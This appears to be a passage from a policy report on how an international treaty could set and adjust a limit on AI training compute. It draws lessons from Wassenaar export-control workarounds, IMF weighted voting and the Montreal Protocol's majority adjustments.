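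Many of the changes that still pass loosen controls. As industry improves, ordinary products cross the performance thresholds in the lists, so the participants share an interest in raising them. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes several recent increases agreed through the regimes, including one from 1 to 2 kilowatts for a common type of industrial laser. A new kind of device, such as a quantum computer, may fit no existing entry, and it stays off the list until every participant agrees to add one. Consensus has therefore worked better for raising thresholds than for adding restrictions. A compute limit meant to cap AI capability would have to be lowered, which is the kind of change a single objector can most easily block.

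The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member. The group recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA and RNA, which now covers those that make continuous chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. This suggests that the main obstacle in Wassenaar is Russia's membership and not consensus by itself, although the two groups control different goods and one DNA entry is weak evidence.

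WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. If exclusion also required consensus, Russia could presumably veto it. Russia may also be blocking new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

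### Matching controls without a vote

The United States was the first major supplier to adopt a broad package of controls, although some European countries already had national lists. On 6 September 2024, it began requiring licences to export certain quantum computing items, chipmaking equipment, 3D-printing equipment and technology for gate-all-around transistors to any country. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, which allows smaller and more efficient chips. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2024), the controls resulted from extensive discussions with international partners.

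The rule also made it easier to export to states that adopted equivalent controls. Under a new licence exception, an American company can ship a listed quantum component without an individual licence to a partner country that has adopted an equivalent control on that component. Otherwise, the company must apply for a licence. The US presumes approval for a group of close partners and refusal for destinations such as China and Russia, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. Eligibility varies by item, so a country can qualify for quantum components and not for chipmaking tools.

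No international body decides which controls are equivalent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, publishes its own chart of eligible countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor*. *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items* (2024), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the result a "new plurilateral control regime". The regime has no founding document or voting rule. Because Wassenaar is not a treaty, its participants did not need the permission for side agreements that Article 41 of the Vienna Convention governs.

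At first, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted separate national control lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025). EU law allows but does not oblige a member state to require licences for goods on another's list. In May 2024 ministers from the member states asked for further work on an EU-wide solution, and Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, called for moving towards "one set of uniform EU controls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

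The European Commission may legally add goods to the common EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or by ratifying a treaty. Russia was blocking any new Wassenaar commitments, so the Commission had none to act on. The member states therefore made the commitments themselves. On 23 May 2025 they informed the Commission that all of them had agreed to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as sufficient and put the items in a separate "500 series" of the EU list, which took effect on 15 November 2025.

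That is a generous reading of the Commission's power, since the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted none of the new entries. The Commission still relied on acceptance by all 27 member states, so one reluctant government might have stopped the plan. Cyprus, the only EU country outside Wassenaar, must also apply the new controls.

The United Kingdom followed with similar entries on 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). South Korea then extended its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools on 1 September 2026. Norway belongs to Wassenaar but not to the EU. It keeps its own list aligned with the EU's, so it was likely to adopt the next round of European changes too, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

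That round came into force on 20 November 2026, after the member states accepted a second set of commitments in April. It covers more data-centre chips and several tools used with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns. The EU's sanctions on Russia use the same list to define banned dual-use goods, so Europeans may not sell the added items to Russia, even though its veto kept them off the Wassenaar list. By 2026 the improvised response had become almost routine. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) sought another five years of the power to update the list, and it counted the commitments made outside consensus as an ordinary use of that power.

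### Speed and uneven rules

A state acting alone can impose controls faster than a group can. The US rule applied at once to most of the goods it covered, while the first EU-wide controls came more than fourteen months after the American ones. If training efficiency triples each year, a fixed compute limit would loosen about 3.7-fold in that time. The second European round took about seven months from the April commitments, long enough for the limit to loosen almost twofold.

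The states also had no common text to copy, and their rules for chips differ. The rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power on which an Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000. Some also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of certain dies (the pieces of silicon in a chip). The National Law Review gives the European thresholds, and Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) gives the Korean and American ones.

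| Exporting state | Licence needed at any density | Licence needed for less powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | TPP of 4,800 or more | Certain chips, depending on density |
| European Union | TPP of 6,000 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, if density is at least 5.92 and the chip is for data centres |
| South Korea | TPP of 6,000 or more | None under this entry |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 needs a licence under the American threshold but not under the Korean one. In the EU, it depends on the chip's relevant die area. At 800 square millimetres, its density is 6.25 and the exporter needs a licence. At 1,000 square millimetres, the density is 5 and this rule does not apply. The United States can close part of the gap because its controls also cover some foreign shipments that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Few other states could do this, so the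 system depends heavily on one government.

### Which defects would matter for a limit on training

The other suppliers could work around Russia because it makes few of the chips and tools in question, so controls without it still cover most of the supply. A Dutch veto would have been far more serious, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. "Like-minded" states are not always equally willing to impose controls. The Netherlands did restrict ASML's exports to China, but under American pressure, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*.

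For a compute limit, the United States and China are in the position of the Netherlands, not Russia. Other states could agree on a lower limit in a few months without asking them, but it would not apply where most large training runs take place. The workaround's most serious defect for a training limit is therefore that it binds only the states that agree to it. This is often tolerable for export controls, because sellers can refuse to supply China without its consent. A training limit has to operate inside the host state, which must either agree or give in to outside pressure, such as a refusal to sell it chips. That pressure might work on China, but it is hard to see it working on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

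Training limits also burden states differently from export controls. A state that restricts exports loses some sales, but its own companies keep using the technology. A state that accepts a lower training limit holds back its own developers while developers elsewhere carry on, so it would want much firmer assurance that other states were limiting theirs too. Matching national laws provide little such assurance. US officials can read another country's export list and judge whether it is equivalent, but they could not tell from a Chinese law whether anyone was enforcing a compute limit inside Chinese data centres. China would also be unlikely to let US officials be the sole judges of whether its law counted. A group that relied on national laws would still need some system of inspection.

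States could agree on a common text more easily for training limits than for chip export controls, but the lack of one would also do more harm. The EU's export list fills about 250 pages, whereas a compute limit needs one number and a rule for counting operations. A developer can rent a data centre in the country with the loosest threshold more easily than a chipmaker can move a factory there, so even a small difference in how states count FLOP could draw the largest runs to one place.

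Acting without a vote also makes it easier to loosen a rule. In November 2026 the EU narrowed its own controls on quantum technology without needing any other government's approval. Quantum computers stayed on the list, but a general entry stopped covering the technology to develop and produce them. If a host state could raise its compute limit alone, its rivals would have a strong reason to raise theirs, and the common limit might not last long. A treaty would avoid this risk and keep most of the advantage of speed if it required a joint decision to raise the limit but let any party adopt a lower one for itself.

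The criticism that a few suppliers make rules for everyone applies more strongly to export controls than to limits on training. States that cannot buy the controlled goods had no part in writing the lists, and in 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that criticised undue restrictions on technology for peaceful use in developing countries. A compute limit that the United States and China adopted for themselves would restrain their own developers first, so outsiders could not fairly describe it as a rule made only for others. States without large developers might instead complain that they shared the risks of the biggest training runs but had no say in their size. The original criticism would apply to the compute limit too if the group enforced it by withholding chips from everyone else, especially if its members kept models more capable than any newcomer could train under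 the limit.

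## The International Monetary Fund: votes weighted by size

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives larger members more votes, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement gives every participant the same veto. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. A compute treaty could weight votes by the computing power each state hosts, but the United States hosts so much that it would have a veto under almost any voting rule.

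### Quotas, votes and the 85% requirement

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. It also gets an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502% of the total, according to the amendment text published by the Parliament of Australia. These help small members only slightly. The United States has 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026). Seventeen African countries that share a seat on the Executive Board together have 1.40% of the votes.

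The Board takes many decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast, but any change in quotas requires 85% of the total voting power under the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement (reproduced by the Department of Justice Canada). An amendment to the Articles needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. It then binds every member, including those that opposed it, whereas a member's quota cannot change without its consent.

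Any member or group with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block a change. The United States can do so alone, because all the other members together hold only 83.51%. No other member or pair of other members can block a change, but Japan, China and Germany could together.

The United States' veto depends on the percentage of votes required. The original Articles of 1944, in the text held by GovInfo, required only 80% of the votes to change quotas, and members later raised this to 85%. At 80%, the United States would no longer have a veto, because its share has fallen below 20%. A treaty with weighted votes therefore has to protect the required percentage as carefully as the votes.

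### The 2010 reform

On 15 December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, approved a reform that would double total quotas and move votes towards emerging economies. China's share of quotas was to rise from about 4% to 6.4%. The United States' share of the votes would fall only slightly, from 16.73% to 16.48%, according to IMF figures from November 2010, so it would keep its veto. The resolution could not have passed without the American vote, and the Obama administration supported it.

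However, the new quotas could not take effect until members had also accepted an amendment on how the Executive Board is chosen, which again required 85% of the votes. US law also required Congress to specifically authorise any change in the US quota before the government could consent to it (Congressional Research Service, 2015). By April 2015 a majority of members had approved the reform, and US acceptance would have been enough to bring it into force.

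Congress passed the law in December 2015, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016, five years and six weeks after the governors approved it. According to PolicyRisk's *§286xx Quota Increase*, the law allowed the United States to increase its quota by about SDR 40.9 billion, but only to the extent that Congress provided the money in advance.

Congress held up the other members for five years simply by not acting on the reform, even though their governments and the US government had agreed to it.

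The IMF could wait for approval because it could borrow from its members in the meantime. The Express Tribune reported that the approval, which brought quotas to some $660 billion, would let the Fund abandon some of these "makeshift mechanisms". A compute limit has no obvious substitute like this borrowing, since lower limits elsewhere would not apply to training runs in the state that was delaying the amendment.

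### The sixteenth quota review

The IMF's latest completed review has run into the same obstacle, even though it requires less of the United States. On 15 December 2023 the governors proposed raising every quota by 50%, which would leave each member's share of the votes almost exactly the same.

The increase takes effect only if members holding 85% of quotas consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members holding 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). They included China, Russia and Iran, but not the United States. If every member except the United States consented, the total would reach only about 82.6%.

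Once again the US government has not opposed the change. The president's fiscal 2026 budget request asked Congress to approve it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would do so within the year, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. In May the Executive Board extended the deadline for consents by another six months, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). On 17 October the Fund's steering committee was still calling for faster implementation, according to PressAfrik's *Dette, conflits et choc de prix* (2026). But Washington seems to feel little urgency, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 14 October that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World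 Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

The Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority, which keeps the proposal from lapsing while the United States delays it. Extensions would help less with a compute limit, because a proposed cut becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. Suppose governments agreed to divide the limit by three, but the cut took effect three years late. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would have grown 27-fold by then, so the reduced limit would permit nine times as much effective compute as the original limit did when they agreed.

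### What the votes would measure

The best public estimate of national shares still comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). In its dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States hosted about 75% of total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, gives the same two figures and about 5% for the European Union, but cites no source for them, so the European figure is only a rough guide.

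China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, although Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real or a result of incomplete data. If a treaty had fixed the votes in early 2022, China would have had a veto over any decision that needed more than 60% of the votes. If the votes had been fixed in March 2025, it would have had a veto only over decisions that needed more than 85%. Fixed shares can preserve an outdated balance for decades, but updating them to follow the data would change who has a veto from year to year, partly because of errors in the data.

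States would also disagree about what to count. When they negotiated the first IMF quotas in 1944, Britain wanted quotas to reflect its trade with its colonies, and the United States wanted them to reflect the size of its economy, according to T20 Brasil. If votes depended on compute, a country with many foreign-owned data centres would want to count it by location. The United States might prefer to count it by ownership, since its companies have data centres abroad, and China might want votes for computing power that its companies rent elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues measure only location and point out that a system's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it.

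Private owners have about 85% of the computing power in the dataset, so companies' building decisions would largely determine how many votes each state had. A developer that opened a large data centre abroad would shift votes to the host country. IMF members get votes by contributing money that the Fund can lend to others, but votes based on compute would reward states for building the capacity that the treaty was meant to control. They would also give states a reason to declare all their data centres, which might help inspectors.

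### A worked example at 85%

Take an illustration in which the United States has 75% of the votes, China 15%, the EU 5% and all other states 5%. The first two figures follow the 2025 estimate, and the other two are assumptions. Treat the EU and the group of other states as one voter each, and leave out basic votes. (If forty states shared basic votes in the IMF's proportion, the United States would still have about 71%.)

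If a change to the compute limit needs at least 85% of the votes, five coalitions can pass it. A member is decisive in a coalition if the change would fail without that member's votes.

| Coalition in favour | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 90% | United States, China |
| United States, China, EU | 95% | United States, China |
| United States, China, others | 95% | United States, China |
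| United States, EU, others | 85% | United States, EU, others |
| All four | 100% | United States |

The United States is decisive five times, China three times, and the EU and the other states once each. China has three times the EU's votes and is decisive three times as often. The United States has five times China's votes but is decisive less than twice as often, because it still needs partners to pass anything.

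The only coalition that can overrule China has exactly the required 85% of the votes. If China's share rose to 16% and that of the other states fell to 4%, this coalition would fall short and China would gain a veto. The EU and the other states would then never be decisive, although they would still have 9% of the votes. No available estimate of compute is accurate to within one percentage point. The example also makes overruling China look easier than it would be, because it treats the other states as one voter. If they were forty separate governments, China could block a change at its original share with the support of just one of them.

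The result depends heavily on the required share of the votes:

| Votes required | Smallest coalitions that can pass a change | Members with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25%, up to 75% | United States alone | United States |
| Above 75%, up to 80% | United States and any one other | United States |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | United States and China; or United States, EU and others | United States |
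| Above 85%, up to 90% | United States and China | United States, China |
| Above 90%, up to 95% | United States, China and either the EU or the others | United States, China |
| Above 95% | All four | All four |

The United States has a veto at any requirement above 25%, because the other three have only 25% of the votes between them. At a simple majority, it could also set the limit for everyone on its own, and even raise it. China has a veto only above 85%. A 90% requirement would give a veto to the same two states as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, without naming them.

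A cap on any one state's votes could remove the American veto, but it would have to be severe. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes, the treaty would have to count no more than 10 points for any member. The United States and China would then have 10 votes each, and the EU and the others would have 5 each. The United States would have exactly one-third of the votes, too few to block a change alone. It would also have only twice as many votes as the EU, despite having fifteen times as much compute.

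### Vetoes for named states

Other treaties give vetoes to particular states or groups of states. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five can block an amendment by not ratifying it, but an amendment that takes effect binds every member.

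The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, gives many more states a veto over amendments. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of the board's 35 members are elected, so a state can gain or lose a veto from one year to the next. The amendment takes effect only after a majority that includes all of these states has ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify. No amendment has ever passed.

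Governments that can veto amendments to the UN Charter have not always done so. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained. All the permanent members nevertheless ratified it, and it came into force in August 1965. They probably did not want to offend the many newly independent states that were asking for seats. Enlarging the Council also left their vetoes intact, whereas lowering a compute limit would directly restrain a host state's developers.

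Naming the states that hold a veto avoids disputes about how to measure compute, and no state can gain a veto by building data centres. But the list is hard to change. The UN Charter still names the five powers chosen in 1945, and each would have to ratify its own removal. A compute treaty that named the United States and China could leave a third major host state that emerged ten years later without a veto, while a state that had lost most of its developers kept one.

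### Whether the largest hosts should have the most votes

The case for weighted voting, like Scher and colleagues' case for two vetoes, rests on enforcement. If each state had one vote, a majority could approve a cut that the United States, with about three-quarters of the computing power, did not intend to carry out. Under weighted voting, the cut would fail openly, so other governments would not restrain their own developers in the belief that American companies were doing the same. A host state is also more likely to join a treaty that cannot overrule it.

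A rule that a host state resists is probably worth more than that argument implies. If the treaty made majority decisions binding, a cut adopted over American objections would still be a legal obligation, and other governments, American campaigners and some developers could press the US government to honour it. If the vote failed, they would have no such obligation to cite. How much this matters depends on whether the host state would eventually comply or leave the treaty.

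The main objection to weighting votes by compute is that the states whose developers the limit restrains would control it. The comparison with the IMF is misleading here because the Fund's largest members are mostly lenders, and their votes help protect money they have put in. Votes based on compute would be closer to giving the IMF's heaviest borrowers the most say over the conditions of their loans. Countries with hardly any AI data centres would have almost no votes.

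A lighter form of weighting would still give the United States a veto. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer at first required a majority that also accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. If a similar test were based on compute, other countries could not meet it without the United States, because together they have only about a quarter of the total.

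Changing the default outcome would weaken the American veto more than adjusting the weights. If the limit fell every year unless members with 85% of the votes blocked the reduction, the United States could not block it alone. It would have to persuade China, or else the EU and all the other states together. As the largest host, the United States would still have by far the most votes, but it might refuse to sign a treaty on those terms.

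## The Montreal Protocol: majority decisions that bind every party

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers if the parties cannot reach consensus. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it. No single country can block the change, whereas the United States can block an IMF quota increase that every other member wants.

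The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1985 governments adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (the "ozone convention"), which set no limits. The Protocol added limits in 1987. Every country has ratified both treaties, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2018).

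### How an adjustment works

In the Protocol, a change to an existing limit is an "adjustment". The current procedure in paragraph 9 of UNEP's *Article 2* starts with a review of the science and available technology, which must take place at least every four years. The Secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. A proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The UN notifies every party of the result, and the adjustment binds them all six months later, unless the decision sets another date. It needs no ratification, and no party can opt out.

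In practice the first adjustments took a little longer. The parties adopted one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The next set, adopted in November 1992, took almost ten months to come into force. Including the six months' notice required before the meeting, an adjustment takes roughly 14 to 16 months from proposal to legal force. If training efficiency tripled every year, a compute limit would loosen about fourfold in that time. The parties could shorten the wait after adoption by naming an earlier date in the decision, but they could not shorten the notice period this way.

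The same procedure covers changes to each chemical's "ozone-depleting potential", which measures the damage it does relative to a common CFC. A country's consumption is the sum of its tonnages multiplied by these potentials, so raising a chemical's potential can make a country's limit harder to meet without changing the limit itself. A compute treaty could likewise use one procedure for changing both its limit and its rule for counting FLOP, so that nobody could loosen the limit through an easier vote on definitions.

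Paragraph 11 lets any party adopt stricter measures than the Protocol requires, so a government that fails to win a tighter limit for everyone can still impose it at home.

### From a consumption test to a double majority

In the original 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Countries that together used more than half could block any adjustment, however few they were. This protected industrial countries from being outvoted by states that used hardly any CFCs, but it gave developing countries no matching protection.

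In June 1990 the parties replaced the earlier voting rule with the present double majority, through UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990). They needed China and India to join, and both had held out for money and technology. The original Protocol already let developing countries with low consumption comply ten years later than the others. The amendment extended that delay to the newly controlled chemicals and created a fund to help these countries comply. A separate majority for developing countries was most likely part of that bargain.

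The consumption test would also have eventually given the remaining CFC users a veto over any faster phase-out. Industrial countries' share of consumption would have fallen towards zero as they gave up CFCs, while developing countries could go on using them for another ten years. Votes based on compute could create a similar problem.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, sees the change as making it easier to set policy without the consent of some important actors. That is true of individual countries, but the industrial countries kept a veto as a group. Suppose 150 developing countries and 50 industrial countries vote. A proposal needs 134 votes, so any 67 parties can block it. But 25 industrial countries can also block it, because a proposal needs a majority of their group as well. The separate majority required of developing countries has no effect here, since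 any 134 votes must include at least 84 from that group. It would matter if the groups were closer in size. With 30 parties in each, a proposal could otherwise pass with 40 votes, only ten of them from developing countries.

A compute treaty could divide its parties into host states and everyone else, but each host state's power to block changes would depend on how many states counted as hosts. If only the United States and China did, a majority of the group would require both, so each would have the same veto as under the draft by Scher and colleagues. If ten states counted, an adjustment would need six of them, and the United States would need four allies in the group to block it. The Protocol gives later deadlines to developing countries whose annual consumption of the original chemicals is below 0.3 kilograms per person. A compute treaty could similarly define host states by a minimum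 amount of hosted computing power. The United States and China would presumably press for a high minimum to keep the group small.

The 1987 text also scheduled one cut to take effect without a further decision. Industrial countries were to halve their CFC use from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. An earlier UNEP draft had set the consumption threshold at half, so the final version made the cut harder to stop. The United States accepted this, which suggests that a large state may sign a treaty with automatic cuts if they are far enough in the future and its industry can tolerate them. The parties never tested the clause, because in 1990 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

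### Where adjustment ends and amendment begins

A majority can change the limits only for chemicals the Protocol already controls. To add a new one, the parties must amend the Protocol under the rules of the ozone convention. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only those that ratify it.

The Protocol originally provided that a decision to add a chemical would "become effective" once two-thirds of the parties had voted for it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence, which reduced what a vote could do. The meeting that adopted the amendment also gave developing countries more protection in votes.

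Ratification of amendments has been slow and uneven. In September 1999, 170 states were parties to the Protocol, but DeSombre counts 136 that had joined the London Amendment, 99 that had joined the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 and 24 that had joined the Montreal Amendment of 1997. Almost seven years after the Copenhagen meeting, 71 parties had not accepted its controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many companies were using in place of CFCs. Later adjustments to the HCFC limits presumably did not bind those states, since they had no HCFC limit to adjust.

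HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. Industry then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The parties agreed to phase down HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 15 October 2016, which each party again had to ratify (Ozone Secretariat, *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment*, 2017). The United States did so six years later, in October 2022.

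Developers could respond to a compute limit in a similar way. If the treaty covered only the original training of a model, they could put more computation into fine-tuning, distillation or running finished models. Controlling each of these would take an amendment, which host states could decline to ratify. The drafters could avoid much of this trouble by setting limits on these uses from the start, even limits too loose to affect anyone, so that a majority could tighten them later. A duty to report would not be enough alone. In 1990 the parties listed HCFCs as "transitional substances", on which countries had to supply data, but they still needed another amendment two years later to restrict them.

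### Seven rounds of adjustments

The parties have adjusted the Protocol at seven meetings: in London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Vienna (1995), Montreal (1997), Beijing (1999), Montreal again (2007) and Quito (2018), according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The first two brought the largest changes for CFCs. These were the limits for industrial countries:

| Decision | Permitted consumption of the main CFCs |
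|---|---|
| Original Protocol, 1987 | 80% of the 1986 level from July 1993, then 50% from July 1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | None from 1996 |

Within five years, a promise to halve consumption had become a ban, and no country had to ratify the change.

Other adjustments were much smaller. In 1995 the parties lowered the cap on HCFCs, which the treaty defines partly as a percentage of each country's earlier CFC use. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* does this by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The text lowering a compute limit could be just as short.

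The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at each of their London and Copenhagen meetings. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting*, negotiators preparing for London put the amendment in a text for governments to ratify and the adjustments in a separate text in the form of a decision. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, but the London Amendment didn't come into force until August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

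The parties do not seem to have voted on any of these adjustments. In *Framework for the Future*, a study of voting in climate negotiations, Kemp (2014) reports that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had passed all their decisions by consensus, including the first six rounds of adjustments. They also appear to have adopted the later Quito adjustment by consensus. Kemp argues that the possibility of a vote helps to produce consensus, because a state that expects to lose has a reason to settle.

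The argument is plausible, and it fits the Novichok case under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Protocol's record is weak evidence for it. The ozone parties might have agreed anyway, since the main producers had come to support the cuts, and nobody knows whether a large country would have obeyed an adjustment it had voted against. Kemp also cites a survey in which 79% of international institutions worked by consensus although only 47% had it in their rules, so many bodies avoid votes even when their rules don't require consensus.

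### Why producers did not block the cuts

The US industry's lobby group (the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy) and DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called for international regulation while governments were still negotiating the Protocol. DeSombre attributes this mainly to domestic law. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, and stricter rules looked inevitable. American companies preferred a common international limit to national rules that did not bind their foreign competitors.

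The companies do not seem to have had substitutes ready to sell. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, after governments had signed the ozone convention. That year the Alliance said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future, and DeSombre finds no sign that the companies were hiding better results. Yet by 1988, DuPont and others were announcing substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

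Regulation made research into substitutes worth funding. Many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, so they needed customers who had to switch. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, at a rate that rose from $1.37 per pound to $5.35 by 1995. By then the tax had roughly tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals.

The Protocol also allowed exceptions. At the Soviet Union's request, it let industrial countries count production from certain factories already under construction (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution*). After a phase-out, the parties could still allow production for "essential" uses. In 1992 they set up a process for judging applications, and they turned down a number of them, so the exemption did not become a general way to avoid the phase-outs.

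The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. Much of this money buys equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in industrial countries, which gave those companies another reason to support the treaty. Developing countries' obligations also depended partly on whether richer countries paid. A developing country that cannot meet its obligations because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the Secretariat, and the parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the case.

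Companies had no vote, but their employees sat on the expert panels that advised the parties. DeSombre describes people from the oil and gas industry who studied how to replace halons, the ozone-depleting chemicals in fire extinguishers, and then changed how their own companies fought fires. The reports behind the London decisions drew on more than 500 scientists and other experts, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). With so many contributors, no single company could easily control what the parties knew about substitutes.

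### Trade limits on non-parties

Article 4 discouraged companies from trying to escape the limits by moving to a country outside the Protocol. Under the version adopted in London, parties had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-parties. A state that had not joined could avoid the bans if it supplied data and a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied.

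The London Amendment extended these rules to amendments. Each state can still reject an amendment, but a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical and risks losing trade in it.

A compute treaty could copy this most directly by barring its parties from selling AI chips to states outside it. Like the export controls discussed earlier, that would put little pressure on the United States. An import ban might put more pressure on American developers. If the European Union, Japan and other large markets banned models trained above the limit, a developer in a host state outside the treaty would lose customers even though its own government permitted the training run.

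Such a ban would be hard to enforce at the border. Inspectors can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it. The ozone parties had a similar problem with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Article 4 required the parties to decide by 1994 whether restricting such goods was feasible, and in 1993 they concluded it was not. Importing states could instead require developers to open their training records to inspectors before selling a model, and ban models from developers that refused.

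### How far the model carries over to AI

The largest difference is in what a company can sell once the limit tightens. DuPont could replace a CFC with another chemical that cooled a refrigerator almost as well and did less harm, which helped the Protocol achieve its purpose. A developer's closest substitute for training compute is a more efficient algorithm, which would undermine a compute limit by producing the same capabilities with the same dangers to society. DuPont also had many other products, while several of the leading developers sell little apart from their models.

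Some developers might find a business in narrower systems, such as models for medicine or engineering that stay well below the limit. Nobody can yet name a product that would replace the largest general models, but that doesn't rule one out. In 1986 the CFC industry sincerely believed it had no good alternatives, and two years later it was selling some. But chemical companies were looking for a substitute that did the same job without the harm. With AI, much of what a limit would restrain is the general ability that customers pay for, so an equally good substitute may not exist.

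The preference for common rules applies more closely to AI developers. Much like DuPont, developers asking for international coordination, including Anthropic, do not want to hold back while their competitors go ahead. But DuPont expected strict domestic rules if the negotiations failed. In late 2026 the US government was resisting binding limits, so an American developer that disliked a particular cut to the compute limit could expect to do better without an agreement.

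A fund like the Protocol's would help less with a compute limit, because the states that would lose most are among the richest. It could still win over other countries, perhaps by paying for access to models trained within the limit. Giving poorer states later deadlines, as the Protocol did, would be risky. Companies from industrial countries set up joint ventures in developing ones so that they could keep making ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI developer could similarly keep training above the limit by using a data centre in a state with a later deadline.

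The staggered deadlines also contributed to a black market. DeSombre reports industry estimates from 1995 that smugglers may have supplied up to 20% of the CFCs then in use. In some American ports, CFCs were the second most valuable smuggled good, after narcotics. Most of the smuggled CFCs were used to recharge car air conditioners, so demand was bound to fall as old cars left the roads. Demand for hidden training runs would more likely grow as the limit fell further below the compute developers could otherwise use.

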